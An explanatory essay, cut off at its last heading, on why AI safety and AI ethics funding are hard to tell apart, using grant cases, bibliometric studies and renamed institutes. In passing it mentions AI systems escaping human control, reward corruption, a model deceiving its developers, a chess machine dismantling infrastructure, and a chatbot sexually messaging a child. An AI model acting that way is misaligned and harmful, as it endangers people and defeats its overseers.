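# Why money for AI safety and money for AI ethics are hard to tell apart

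## The two communities and three ways to sort a grant

AI safety and AI ethics are fields of research and advocacy that deal with the harm artificial intelligence can do. AI safety aims to keep AI systems, especially advanced ones, from causing severe harm through malfunction, misuse or misalignment (pursuing goals their makers did not intend). Many counts restrict the term to catastrophic risk. AI ethics deals with the harms and injustices of AI in use, such as discrimination, surveillance, effects on labour and concentrated power. Foundations, companies and governments fund both.

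Researchers, funders and critics often claim that one field receives much more money than the other. Comparing the totals requires deciding which grants and budgets belong to which field. This is difficult partly because "AI safety" and "AI ethics" each refer to both a community (people who know one another, publish in the same places and apply to the same funders) and an agenda (a list of problems). A member of one community can win a grant to work on a problem from the other's list.

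### Communities and agendas

In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff trace the safety community to two small research organisations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. These attracted transhumanists, the "rationalists" of the blog LessWrong and later the effective altruists, who look for the most useful way to spend charitable money. A handful of private donors paid for the early work. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, started a programme on AI risk in 2016 and quickly became the main funder, with $330 million in grants for the field by 2023. Members of the community also hold senior posts in the industry. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano each led the safety team at OpenAI before leaving, Amodei to start Anthropic and Christiano to start a research non-profit. The community's concerns include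 the robustness, interpretability and security of AI systems, and dangers such as biological weapons, cyberwarfare and AI systems that escape human control.

The ethics community grew out of engineering, computing and robot ethics, and has branches in philosophy, sociology, economics, history and other disciplines. Until about 2020, worries over autonomous weapons, lost jobs and biased algorithms drove much of its growth. Its members often use the acronym FATE, for fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. They have their own conferences, and many work in AI ethics jobs that companies and governments created. Campos and Schiff credit the community with unusual success in policy, since most government documents on AI strategy contain long sections on ethics.

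The two lists of problems share many entries. Campos and Schiff say people in both communities may care about privacy, manipulation, misinformation, independent auditing, environmental damage, labour displacement and human rights. They also warn that their broad descriptions "inevitably oversimplify and mischaracterize many individuals and organizations".

Timnit Gebru's case shows how two communities can want similar things and still remain divided. Gebru left Google under pressure after the company asked her not to publish a paper on the problems of large language models. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute and in 2022 set out to launch a "Slow AI" movement. A year later the Future of Life Institute, a safety organisation, called for a pause in AI development. Gebru and other prominent ethics researchers severely criticised the call for emphasising human extinction. Campos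 and Schiff conclude that the safety sector has largely failed to form coalitions with AI ethics, its more natural ally, while keeping close ties with the companies whose products it worries about. Quarrels over public attention and funding have added to the resentment between the two communities.

In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) calls the difference between the fields mostly one of emphasis. He is a mathematician who places his own work mainly on the safety side. He rejects the shorthand of "near-term" for ethics and "long-term" for safety, because many people at the leading AI companies expect the decisive advances within years. He also examines the complaint that safety drains resources from ethics. If the pool of money for both fields is fixed, giving more to one leaves less for the other. But alarm about extreme risks could enlarge the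 pool, and some of the new money could go to ethics. Häggström cites a 2023 study by Grunewald that found a clear rise in attention and resources for AI ethics in the months after the safety community's open letters of that spring. Too much else happened in those months for the study to establish a cause. Even an accurate comparison of totals therefore cannot show whether either field gained at the other's expense.

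Some definitions of AI safety make the comparison impossible. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Work on bias, privacy, misinformation and the private concentration of power then counts as safety. They distinguish the manifest concept, the definition people believe they use, from the operative concept, which governs how people apply the term to particular cases. Many safety researchers would accept the broad definition if asked, yet in practice they often treat research on bias or privacy as marginal to their field. Under the broad definition, almost every ethics grant is also a safety grant, so safety funding would almost never total less than ethics funding. Comparing the two requires the narrower usage, and the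 field has no agreed wording for it.

### Separate authors, overlapping problems

*AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) described AI safety and fair machine learning, a technical branch of AI ethics, as subfields with substantial overlaps but little exchange between them. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 102,329 papers to measure this lack of exchange. The papers came from the 2020 to 2025 proceedings of twelve conferences, four on machine learning, five on language processing and three on fairness, ethics or trustworthy systems.

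Roytburg and Miller filtered the collection twice. They first kept every paper that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, which they had compiled from surveys of each field. In a test on papers they had labelled by hand, this filter let through many irrelevant ones, with false-positive rates of 41.3% for safety and 56% for ethics. They therefore had a language model read each title and abstract and decide whether the paper was mainly about safety or ethics. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

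Roytburg and Miller classified each paper by dividing its number of safety keywords by its total number of safety and ethics keywords. A score of 1 meant a pure safety paper, 0 a pure ethics paper, and anything in between a mixed one. They counted 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed papers (9.5% of the total). They scored each author the same way, using all of that author's papers. Some classifications follow from how the keywords were listed, since "interpretability" and "explainability" count towards safety, while "deepfakes" and "trustworthy AI" count towards ethics.

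Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorship ties joined people from the same side. The share was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller did not get separation this strong when they shuffled the labels or rewired the network at random, so chance does not explain these figures. They also found that a chain of at most five co-authorships could connect 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with an expected 21.5% with random labels.

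The headline percentage does not seem to count mixed authors as a separate group, although they made up 51% of the authors with two or more papers. The three percentages fit together exactly if every tie joins two safety authors, two ethics authors or one of each. For every 100 ties across the divide, there would then be about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591 ties, or 83.1%, would be within one community. Such a network has no mixed authors, so the calculation seems either to leave them out or to assign each of them to the nearer side. Anyone who sorts grants faces the same choice over recipients who do both kinds of work.

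Other results in the paper also weaken the case that the two communities are closed camps. Only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers could reach each other within five co-authorship steps, compared with 16.9% of pairs that cross the divide, so the ethics community is scattered too. At seven steps, the gap in reachability between pairs inside a community and pairs across the divide shrank to one percentage point and was no longer statistically significant. Roytburg and Miller also stress that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two sides. With shuffled community labels the figure was still 52.9%, which suggests that most of this concentration is a general feature of co-authorship.

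Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, looked at the problems instead of the people. On 1 November 2023 they searched two large academic databases for papers on AI that contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and they added others by following citations from eleven influential works. They screened the results and sorted the remaining 383 papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as classifiers that fail on corrupted images. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, which includes systems that modify themselves and the theoretical arguments about existential risk. Kasirzadeh (2025) later wrote in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* that "a very small fraction" of the papers dealt explicitly with extinction and that about two-thirds proposed or tested concrete remedies.

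Several familiar AI ethics topics appear in this safety literature. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found privacy violations under two of their eight risk types, lack of monitoring and system misspecification. Research on explaining a system's decisions also falls under lack of monitoring. Trust and accountability belong to the largest cluster of terms that occur together in the abstracts. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also list embedded bias among the concerns they found.

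The review shows that research published under the name of safety covers far more than catastrophe, but it does not measure how far the two agendas overlap, because it contains no separate sample of ethics papers. Its search terms also bring in much engineering research by people who may never have seen themselves as part of an AI safety movement. It leaves out LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and most preprints, all of which matter a good deal to the community that Campos and Schiff describe.

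A narrower definition of safety changes the count. *Whose Safety?* (Silva 2026, written with Serena Oduro) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. It reserved the word "safety" for work on highly capable systems and on misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk, and put most research on the reliability of narrower systems in a separate class. This produced 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers, nearly two to one, where Roytburg and Miller had found almost equal numbers. The studies also differ in their conferences and their coverage of 2025, so the definition cannot explain the whole gap. But when Silva compared the two sets of labels, the ethics labels agreed closely, while Roytburg and Miller's safety class was wider because it includes robustness and explainability. The balance also depends on the year. By Silva's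 count, ethics led safety by 318 papers to 34 in 2020, and safety led by 1,282 to 1,213 in 2025.

Silva's rules for borderline cases can place the same problem under both ethics and safety. Methods that protect private data during training count as ethics, while attacks that extract private data from a large language model count as safety. Social bias in a language model counts as ethics unless the researchers treat it mainly as a safety problem of advanced models. The companies also draw the line in different places. Most of their published frameworks for managing severe risks leave out discrimination, but Nvidia's covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes of ordinary use.

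Research on the same topic can still differ between the two communities. Only 11.3% of Silva's safety papers mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 77.8% of the ethics papers. Studies with human participants make up about 1% of the safety papers and 10.5% of the ethics papers. The catastrophic topics of control, scheming, dangerous-capability evaluations and biological risk together account for only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers. These figures come from titles and abstracts in main conference programmes and exclude workshops, preprints and company reports. The step that confirmed each paper's class was the least reliable. A second model agreed with it on 85% of papers, but much of that agreement would be expected by chance.

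A co-authorship network records only who works with whom, so two communities can appear separate in it while studying overlapping problems. Both communities study the opacity of AI models. A safety researcher may try to trace the computations inside a model and call this interpretability, while an ethics researcher asks what a rejected loan applicant can find out about the decision and calls this transparency. Safety researchers also study human supervision as "scalable oversight", and ethics researchers study it as "accountability". Their methods differ enough that they don't need each other as co-authors. Separate conferences explain only part of the separation between authors, since 65.8% of Silva's ethics papers appeared at the same general conferences that published 97.1% of the safety papers.

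Many grant recipients are easy to assign to one community because the two are socially divided, although a large group has ties to both. The work itself is hard to classify because the two communities address overlapping problems.

### Kinds of money

A grant is money that a foundation, a government or an individual gives without expecting repayment, either for a particular project or as general support that the recipient can spend on any of its activities. A company budget is what a firm spends on its own staff, computing and outside contracts, and the firm chooses the label. A public programme is money that a government sets aside for a purpose and spends through its own staff or through grants and contracts. *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 letter to *Science* by Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, mentions examples of company and public spending. Major AI companies were reportedly investing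 heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing systems, and the United Kingdom had just put £100 million into a "Foundation Model Taskforce".

An equity investor buys part of a company and hopes to sell the share for more than it cost. Peter Thiel was the lead donor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studied the dangers of AI as capable as people. He also became, as Campos and Schiff recount, the first investor in DeepMind, a company founded to build such AI. Equity supports everything a company does, so including it in a total for safety research counts money for developing AI as money for protection against it.

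Each kind of money also passes through stages. A pledge is a promise of future money, an award is a grant decided for a named recipient, and a payment is money that has changed hands. In July 2026 the Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced an initiative that aims to provide $100 million through 2031 for work on AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. This is a pledge, and only part of it is for AI. In February the foundation had awarded $10 million in exploratory grants to organisations including Stanford's Hoover Institution, and it planned another $10 million for the rest of the year. A table of funding for 2026 could therefore list $10 million, $20 million or $100 million for the same foundation, and counting payments made in instalments would give yet another figure.

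### Three rules and the Packard grants

Once the kind and stage of the money are clear, people commonly assign it to AI safety or AI ethics by its funder, its recipient, or the work it pays for.

Sorting by funder is the quickest method, since it needs only a list of funders and their totals. It works well for a donor with a single purpose but badly for a large general foundation. Sorting by recipient requires a judgement about each organisation. This is easy for a small institute with one mission but harder for the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which has both fields in its name. The Future of Life Institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026) lists a recommended grant of $1.95 million to it for general support. OpenAI is hard to classify for a different reason. Open Philanthropy once granted it $30 million, and Campos and Schiff report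 a long argument over whether the money gained influence for safety at the company or merely helped it build AI faster.

Sorting grants by the work they fund comes closest to showing what most people want to know, which is how much effort goes into each set of problems. But it relies on the funder's description of each grant's purpose, which is often a single line and, for general support, doesn't specify the work.

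The three rules can sort the same grant differently, as two small grants from the Packard Foundation show. The foundation's grant listing, *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*, records $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026, each for twelve months. The money supports the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings where leading scientists from different countries discuss how to reduce risks from AI.

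Judged by its funder, this looks like an ethics grant. Packard is one of the ten founding partners of Humanity AI, a coalition of foundations that funds efforts to shape AI for the public good, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. Packard also files the 2026 grant under "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance", a heading that would fit most ethics grants.

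Both the recipient and the work suggest that this is a safety grant. The recipient, better known as the Safe AI Forum, began as a project under the legal umbrella of FAR.AI, a non-profit that does safety research. It had become independent by May 2025, and *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) gives its purpose as international cooperation on extreme AI risk. Packard's phrase "risks from AI" would also cover discrimination, but the name of the dialogues and the aim of their organiser leave little doubt that the scientists meet to discuss safety.

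| Rule | What decides | 2025 grant, $300,000 | 2026 grant, $150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By funder | Packard's place in Humanity AI | Ethics | Ethics |
| By recipient | The Safe AI Forum's focus on extreme risk | Safety | Safety |
| By work | Meetings of scientists on AI safety | Safety | Safety |

Sorting by the funder's own headings gives a fourth answer. Packard filed the 2025 grant under "Special Initiatives", which belongs to neither side, so this method would count $150,000 as ethics and leave $300,000 unsorted, although both grants support the same meetings. Such a heading may show little more than which department's budget the money came from.

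Packard's other giving makes sorting by funder even less reliable. The foundation supports the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, alongside Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The fund pays for independent research on the safety of the most advanced models, but a strict sort by funder would count Packard's contribution as ethics money. Because the fund passes its money on to researchers (regranting), anyone who added Packard's contribution to the fund's own grants would count the same dollars twice.

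Open Philanthropy has also funded the Safe AI Forum. Its *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses* describes two grants totalling $1,167,513 for the organisation's work on AI policy and files them under potential risks from advanced AI. All three rules count this money as safety funding. The Packard grants, worth $450,000, count as safety or ethics depending on the rule. Reclassifying them changes the difference between the two totals by $900,000, because one total loses $450,000 and the other gains it.

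## What "responsible AI", "trustworthy AI" and "ethical AI" cover

Many funders describe their programmes as "ethical", "trustworthy" or "responsible" AI rather than "AI safety" or "AI ethics". Anyone who sorts this money by label has to decide what each label covers, and the meanings have changed over time and differ between funders.

### "Ethical AI"

In the mid-2010s, "ethical AI" could mean what most people now call AI safety. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, first released in 2014, Hibbard (2015) defined the field as the study of ways to avoid harm to humans. He called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the safety community's two founding organisations, the most important source of funding and research on the general problem, and wrote that most of the institute's money came from charitable contributions.

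Most of the book deals with what safety researchers now call alignment problems. An AI system might take harmful actions because they help with almost any goal. Hibbard's example is a chess machine that dismantles human infrastructure, and even human bodies, to build itself larger circuits. A system might also corrupt the process that generates its rewards. Hibbard doubted that people could write down their values as a set of rules, so he proposed that the system learn those values statistically and act on them.

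The book also covers several subjects that now belong to AI ethics, including workers' falling share of income, autonomous weapons, surveillance and the danger that a small group could use AI to rule everyone else. Hibbard built some of these concerns into his technical design. His formula for the system's goal gives each person's values equal weight, then adjusts the result so that improvements for the least satisfied people count for more. He warned that a private owner could replace the equal weights with weights proportional to shareholdings. He admitted that his design was "extremely intrusive", since the system would have to know every person well enough to predict what they would value.

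A search for the word "ethical" would count the institute's money as AI ethics funding, although the recipient and most of the work suggest it was AI safety funding. Hibbard gave no amounts, and his title page lists the institute as one of his two affiliations. The book is therefore better evidence of how people used the phrase than of who paid for the field. Hibbard also wrote that the US Army Research Office funded research on the ethics of military robots, and that he supported his own work with his pension.

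The phrase later came to describe a different literature. *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (Hadley, 2022) reviewed the many statements of AI ethics issued by companies, governments and other organisations over the previous five years. Their common themes were transparency, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. Hadley found little sign that such statements change what developers do, and noted that companies often use them for marketing or to delay regulation. Money spent on drafting one would normally count as ethics funding, so when classifying funding, the date of a document matters as much as its use of the word "ethical".

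### "Trustworthy AI"

"Trustworthy AI" is mainly a term of public policy and public research funding. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI wrote the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The group published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. The guidelines describe trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and set out seven requirements. In July 2020 the group turned the requirements into a checklist that organisations can apply to their own systems.

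Despite the word "ethics" in the title, members of the safety community contributed to the guidelines. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge reported that its co-founder Jaan Tallinn was one of the 52 experts in the group and that Haydn Belfield and Shahar Avin gave advice.

The main American list comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops standards and measurement methods. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its framework for managing AI risks, names seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. The table below assigns the items in both lists to safety, ethics or both. It uses safety in the broad sense, which includes ordinary malfunctions.

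| Side | European Commission guidelines | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient |
| Ethics | Privacy and data governance; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being | Privacy-enhanced; fair, with harmful bias managed |
| Both | Human agency and oversight; transparency; accountability | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable |

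Several of these assignments are open to dispute. The European experts linked human oversight to people's fundamental rights and to the practical supervision of a system. They included audits, which both communities want, under accountability, along with redress for people harmed by a system. Their well-being requirement mentions future generations, a common concern in the safety community, but they explained it in terms of sustainability and the environment. Privacy is on the ethics side here, although Silva divided it between the two sides and NIST lists the theft of training data under security.

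Restricting safety to catastrophic risk would change the table more, because no item in either list would then belong wholly to safety. NIST's definition of "safe", taken from an international technical standard, is that a system should not endanger human life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. NIST recommends simulation, testing in the intended setting, real-time monitoring and the ability to shut a system down, and it advises developers to learn from transport and healthcare. This advice applies as much to a driverless car or a hospital device as to an advanced general model.

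### "Responsible AI"

Companies, universities and governments all use the label "responsible AI", usually for a bundle that includes fairness, privacy, transparency and safety. Hadley, of the American research organisation RTI International, drew on earlier definitions to describe it as a process that prioritises nine considerations: fairness, accountability, anti-discrimination, privacy, security, participatory engagement, explainability, sustainability and societal impact. Under the rules used in the table, six of these count as ethics, security counts as safety, and accountability and explainability count as both.

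Hadley's examples include safety, though this definition does not name it. She illustrated the failures of AI with racial bias in healthcare algorithms, false arrests after faulty facial recognition, and growing concern over crashes involving driverless cars and driver-assistance technology. She described responsible AI as broader than ethical AI because it also considers legal, economic and cultural questions.

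Hadley then compared nine policies for promoting responsible AI. She expected audits and assessments before a system goes into use, and accountability afterwards, to have the greatest effect, though they also faced the highest barriers to adoption. Audits can address either ethics or safety. New York City requires companies to audit hiring algorithms for bias, an AI ethics concern. Hadley also found that shared standards for assessment had advanced furthest for fully automated tools such as self-driving cars, where the main worry is physical safety. Without a description of the audits, a reader can't tell which kind of work a grant for "responsible AI audits" would fund.

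### Public programmes in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has spent public money on work described with each of these terms. In 2023 UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British research, invited universities to compete for Centres for Doctoral Training in AI. Each centre would train five yearly intakes of doctoral students. UKRI offered up to £117 million for ten to fifteen centres and required every applicant to address at least one of seven priority areas. Six covered the use of AI in science, health, the environment and energy, agriculture and food, defence and security, and the creative industries.

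The seventh area was "Responsible and trustworthy AI". UKRI wanted research into approaches that are "secure, safe, reliable" and that people can understand, trust and investigate when they fail. It also wanted students to learn about "sociotechnical aspects such as fairness, bias and ethics". The phrase "secure, safe, reliable" could come from a safety funder and "fairness, bias and ethics" from an ethics funder, and the call did not give a separate sum for either.

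UKRI announced the twelve successful centres on the eve of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The centres' names give some idea of how well the label predicts their work. The announcement gives only the total award, so the amounts below assume an equal split of £9.75 million per centre.

| Apparent subject | Centres | Share of £117 million |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, broadly defined | York (safety assurance of autonomous systems); Heriot-Watt with Edinburgh (dependable AI for robotics) | £19.5 million |
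| Ethics | Northumbria (citizen-centred AI); Surrey with Royal Holloway (digital media inclusion) | £19.5 million |
| Both | Edinburgh (responsible and trustworthy language processing) | £9.75 million |
| Neither | Seven centres, on subjects such as digital healthcare, agriculture and the environment | £68.25 million |

By this estimate, 58% of the money went to centres whose names suggest neither agenda. Names are weak evidence, because a centre for digital healthcare may well supervise theses on biased diagnoses. A count restricted to catastrophic risk would probably also exclude the two safety centres. The University of York (2023) described its centre's subject as the lifelong safety assurance of increasingly autonomous systems, which is closer to traditional safety engineering than to research on extinction.

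Only one of the twelve winning centres' names contains "responsible" or "trustworthy". UKRI's *Summary of Successful Outline Proposals* (2023), which lists the bids that passed the first stage, includes a King's College London proposal for a centre in "Safe, Trusted and Responsible" AI, but that proposal is not among the twelve winners. Dividing the £117 million according to the shortlist would have credited money to a centre that received none from this competition.

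The UK government used the labels more freely than the list of centres would justify. It promised that every student, whatever their specialism, would receive training in "responsible, trustworthy, and safe AI", and UKRI had made training in responsible innovation a condition for all centres. With at least 50 students each, the twelve centres should train at least 600 people this way. But this training is only one part of a four-year doctorate, so counting the full £117 million as safety or ethics funding would overstate the amount spent on either.

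A second British package shows the same gap between headline and contents. During London Tech Week in 2023 the UK government announced £54 million for "trustworthy and secure" AI. UKRI's *£54m to develop secure AI that can help solve major challenges* divides it into four parts:

- £31 million for a consortium on responsible and trustworthy AI, now known as Responsible AI UK
- £13 million for 13 projects to help the country reach its target of net zero emissions
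- £8 million for two research fellowships
- £2 million for 42 feasibility studies in businesses

The consortium accounts for 57% of the package. The £13 million pays for research that uses AI to address dangers other than those from AI, including work on land management, carbon dioxide capture and resilience to natural hazards. It would be a mistake to count this money as safety or ethics funding merely because its heading included the word "trustworthy".

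Even the £31 million is hard to divide. One could split it equally among the items on a defining list, sharing the "both" items evenly between safety and ethics. Safety would then get £6.9 million under Hadley's nine considerations, £11.1 million under the seven European requirements and £17.7 million under NIST's seven characteristics. No funder works this way, and there is no particular reason to think an equal split is right. But the exercise shows that the choice of list can make the same consortium look mainly like an ethics programme or mainly like a safety programme.

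In early 2024, UKRI's *£100m boost in AI research will propel transformative innovations* announced £2 million for ten six-month research projects to define responsible AI in fields such as education, policing and the creative industries. The £31 million consortium already existed by then. A single national total for "responsible AI" is harder to interpret if the definition varies between fields, though separate definitions may suit the people who work in each one.

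Adding up the headline amounts would also count some of the money at least twice. The government presented the £117 million for doctoral centres as new funding in March 2023, mentioned it again alongside the £54 million package, and included it that autumn in a £118 million package for AI skills. The autumn package awarded the money that had been pledged in March.

### Arguments for and against broad labels

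Funders have good reason to combine the two agendas, because a system that people depend on needs both sets of properties. NIST calls highly secure but unfair systems undesirable, along with accurate systems that nobody can interpret. A credit model that resists every attack is of little use to a bank if it rejects applicants because of their race. A medical system that treats all groups equally is still dangerous if it fails whenever a hospital buys a new scanner.

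The properties also affect one another. When data is sparse, techniques that protect privacy can make a model less accurate, and NIST warns that this loss can affect decisions about fairness. A team that studies only privacy may miss this effect, and fairness researchers who don't study privacy may propose collecting more personal data. Research on such trade-offs serves several requirements, so dividing its budget between safety and ethics would be artificial.

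Critics can answer that a broad label hides priorities. NIST acknowledges that analysing a trade-off doesn't settle how to resolve it, and says the decision depends on the values at stake in each setting. A funder could therefore spend almost everything on security, or almost everything on fairness, and call either programme trustworthy AI. Similarly, Hadley found that many principles in ethics statements are too ambiguous to guide practice.

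The objection is stronger for accounts than for research. One system needing both properties is a reason to fund joint projects, but a funder can still publish how much went to each purpose. UKRI published a four-part breakdown of the £54 million package, which made it possible to separate the climate projects from the rest. A similar breakdown of the £31 million consortium by project would answer most of the questions its name leaves open.

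### From safety to security in the United Kingdom

Governments also rename institutions, which can change the label on their funding while much of the work continues. Britain's AI Safety Institute grew out of the government's Foundation Model Taskforce. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced that it would become the AI Security Institute.

In a written statement to the UK Parliament, Kyle said that the new name better reflected priorities the team had always had, and that the team's work did not centre on bias or freedom of speech. His letter to a select committee (UK Parliament, 2025) lists chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the institute's concerns. The institute also gained a team on criminal misuse, in partnership with the Home Office, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth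 and deliver Plan for Change*.

The claim of continuity is only partly convincing. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said that it had focused on security from the start, but Fortune (2025) noted that it had also worked on societal issues such as the manipulation of public opinion. When the government launched it in November 2023, the institute's stated aim was to explore all the risks of AI, which eWeek notes included social harms. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Kyle insisted that the work would not change. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI's social effects, objected that the government had explicitly cut bias from the institute's scope.

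Both men could be right if the institute had spent little on bias before. Finding out whether any money moved because of the renaming would take a record of the institute's spending by project before and after February 2025, not just speeches about its remit. The government also said that it dealt with bias elsewhere. Kyle's statement, as Parallel Parliament (2025) reproduces it, refers to his department's "fairness innovation challenge". Dropping bias from one institute's remit therefore doesn't by itself mean that the government spent less on AI ethics.

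The new name creates two problems for anyone comparing totals. A search for "AI safety" would miss the institute after February 2025, although its work on biological weapons and cyber-attacks fits even a narrow definition of safety. Counting the institute's whole budget as safety money would overstate spending on catastrophic risk, because the institute also works on fraud and child sexual abuse.

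### Three names for one American centre

In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established NIST's American AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from its name. At least one of its main activities continued. The institute had created a taskforce, with partners from across the government, to test the risks of AI for national security. NIST reports that the taskforce kept growing under the new centre and had members from more than ten agencies by May 2026.

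The institute's consortium of outside organisations kept its old name longer. NIST announced it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, and more than 280 organisations joined. On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and gave it new goals, including wider adoption of AI and the promotion of American technology. The new goals suggest that more than the name changed, although NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* state that much of the previous work will continue, and the agency restarted the group on chemical and biological security.

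One of the consortium's six task groups, Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations, sounds like an AI ethics project, though most of its work would count as safety in the broad sense. NIST runs it with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, to help analysts use language models with confidence. The group covers misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack, but not discrimination.

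The meaning of a label can also change while the wording stays the same. According to a notice that now introduces NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST is still working on the revision. The current text explains fairness partly in terms of equity, so the new version could narrow the ethics side of "trustworthy AI".

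On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The order covers websites, reports, policy papers and other documents that are not statutes, according to the full text in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Agencies do not have to change grants and contracts they have already issued. New calls for proposals appear to fall under the rule, so federal grants for the same kind of research may use different terms before and after the order.

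For now, the new term covers the same technology. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that the order borrows the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, although officials have 60 days to propose another. By 30 September, NIST's general page on AI, which dates from 2017, had been retitled *Super intelligence*. *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that the department applied the change to emails, speeches and job titles but kept the old words in legal language and historical records.

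The former AI Safety Institute now has its third name. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and it still evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that the defence department followed in November, renaming its central AI office and promising that existing programmes and calls to industry would continue uninterrupted.

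This change could distort keyword counts of safety funding especially. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human abilities, so the word has been a fairly good sign that a grant concerned extreme risk. In American federal documents, it can now refer to any AI. The Navy, for example, has asked for "Super Intelligence" concepts for the systems in its next attack submarine, and a search that used the term to identify safety research would count that money too.

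## "Trust and safety" and company spending

Online platforms use the word "safety" for work that mostly has nothing to do with making AI systems safe. Trust and safety is the company function that protects users of online services from abuse, fraud and harmful content. Its staff remove posts that break the rules, close fake accounts, answer reports of harassment and look for adults who prey on children. TikTok removed more than 86 million fake accounts in the first quarter of 2026, according to Khusoko (2026). It took down more than 500 million videos in 2024, according to *TikTok touts $2bn of online safety and trust measures* (Leesa-nguansuk, 2025).

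Most trust and safety work tries to stop people, such as scammers and bullies, from using a service to hurt other users. AI safety deals with dangers from AI systems themselves, such as a model deceiving its developers. Removing a video that encourages self-harm therefore does not make any AI system safer. Platforms also use the word "safety" for purposes even further from AI safety or AI ethics. TikTok's *Quarterly Safety Report* (2026) is written for advertisers and covers protecting their brands' reputations.

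### Where trust and safety meets AI safety

Chatbots make this distinction harder to draw. If an adult sends a child sexual messages on a video platform, the trust and safety team deals with the adult, but if a chatbot sends them, the company has to deal with the model, through its training, filters or age limits. Preventing this counts as both AI safety in the broad sense and AI ethics, since the harm comes from an AI product in ordinary use. A count of AI safety spending restricted to catastrophic risk would leave it out.

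AI companies also have teams that look for customers who misuse their models. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of the company's safety goals, calls this area "safeguards" and lists it alongside security, alignment and policy. One goal is to build a system by January 2027 that can investigate attacks with little or no human involvement. It would look for patterns across many users and conversations, as a platform's fraud team does across accounts. But Anthropic's main example is espionage, and the same area includes classifiers that block help with biological weapons, a risk that even the narrowest definition of AI safety covers. One team's budget can therefore fund AI safety work that uses trust and safety methods.

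The two fields also overlap when AI models moderate content. TikTok says automated technology removes 80% of the content that violates its policies, according to EMARKETER's *TikTok lays off hundreds of content moderators*, which also reports 500 layoffs in Malaysia, mostly in content management. OECD's *TikTok Cuts Moderators to Boost AI Content Moderation* (2025) records a later round of cuts as an "AI hazard" that could affect workers, children and the general public.

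Replacing a moderator with a model does not turn a trust and safety budget into an AI safety budget, because the model is doing the same job. Some of the work on the model may belong to one of the two research fields, though. Testing whether it wrongly removes posts in a minority dialect is AI ethics. Making it harder to fool with disguised versions of banned videos is robustness research, which many counts include under AI safety. Labelling synthetic videos is also a borderline case, because it tells viewers about the output of AI models without changing the models. Khusoko reports that TikTok has labelled more than three billion videos as AI-generated.

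### What TikTok says it spends

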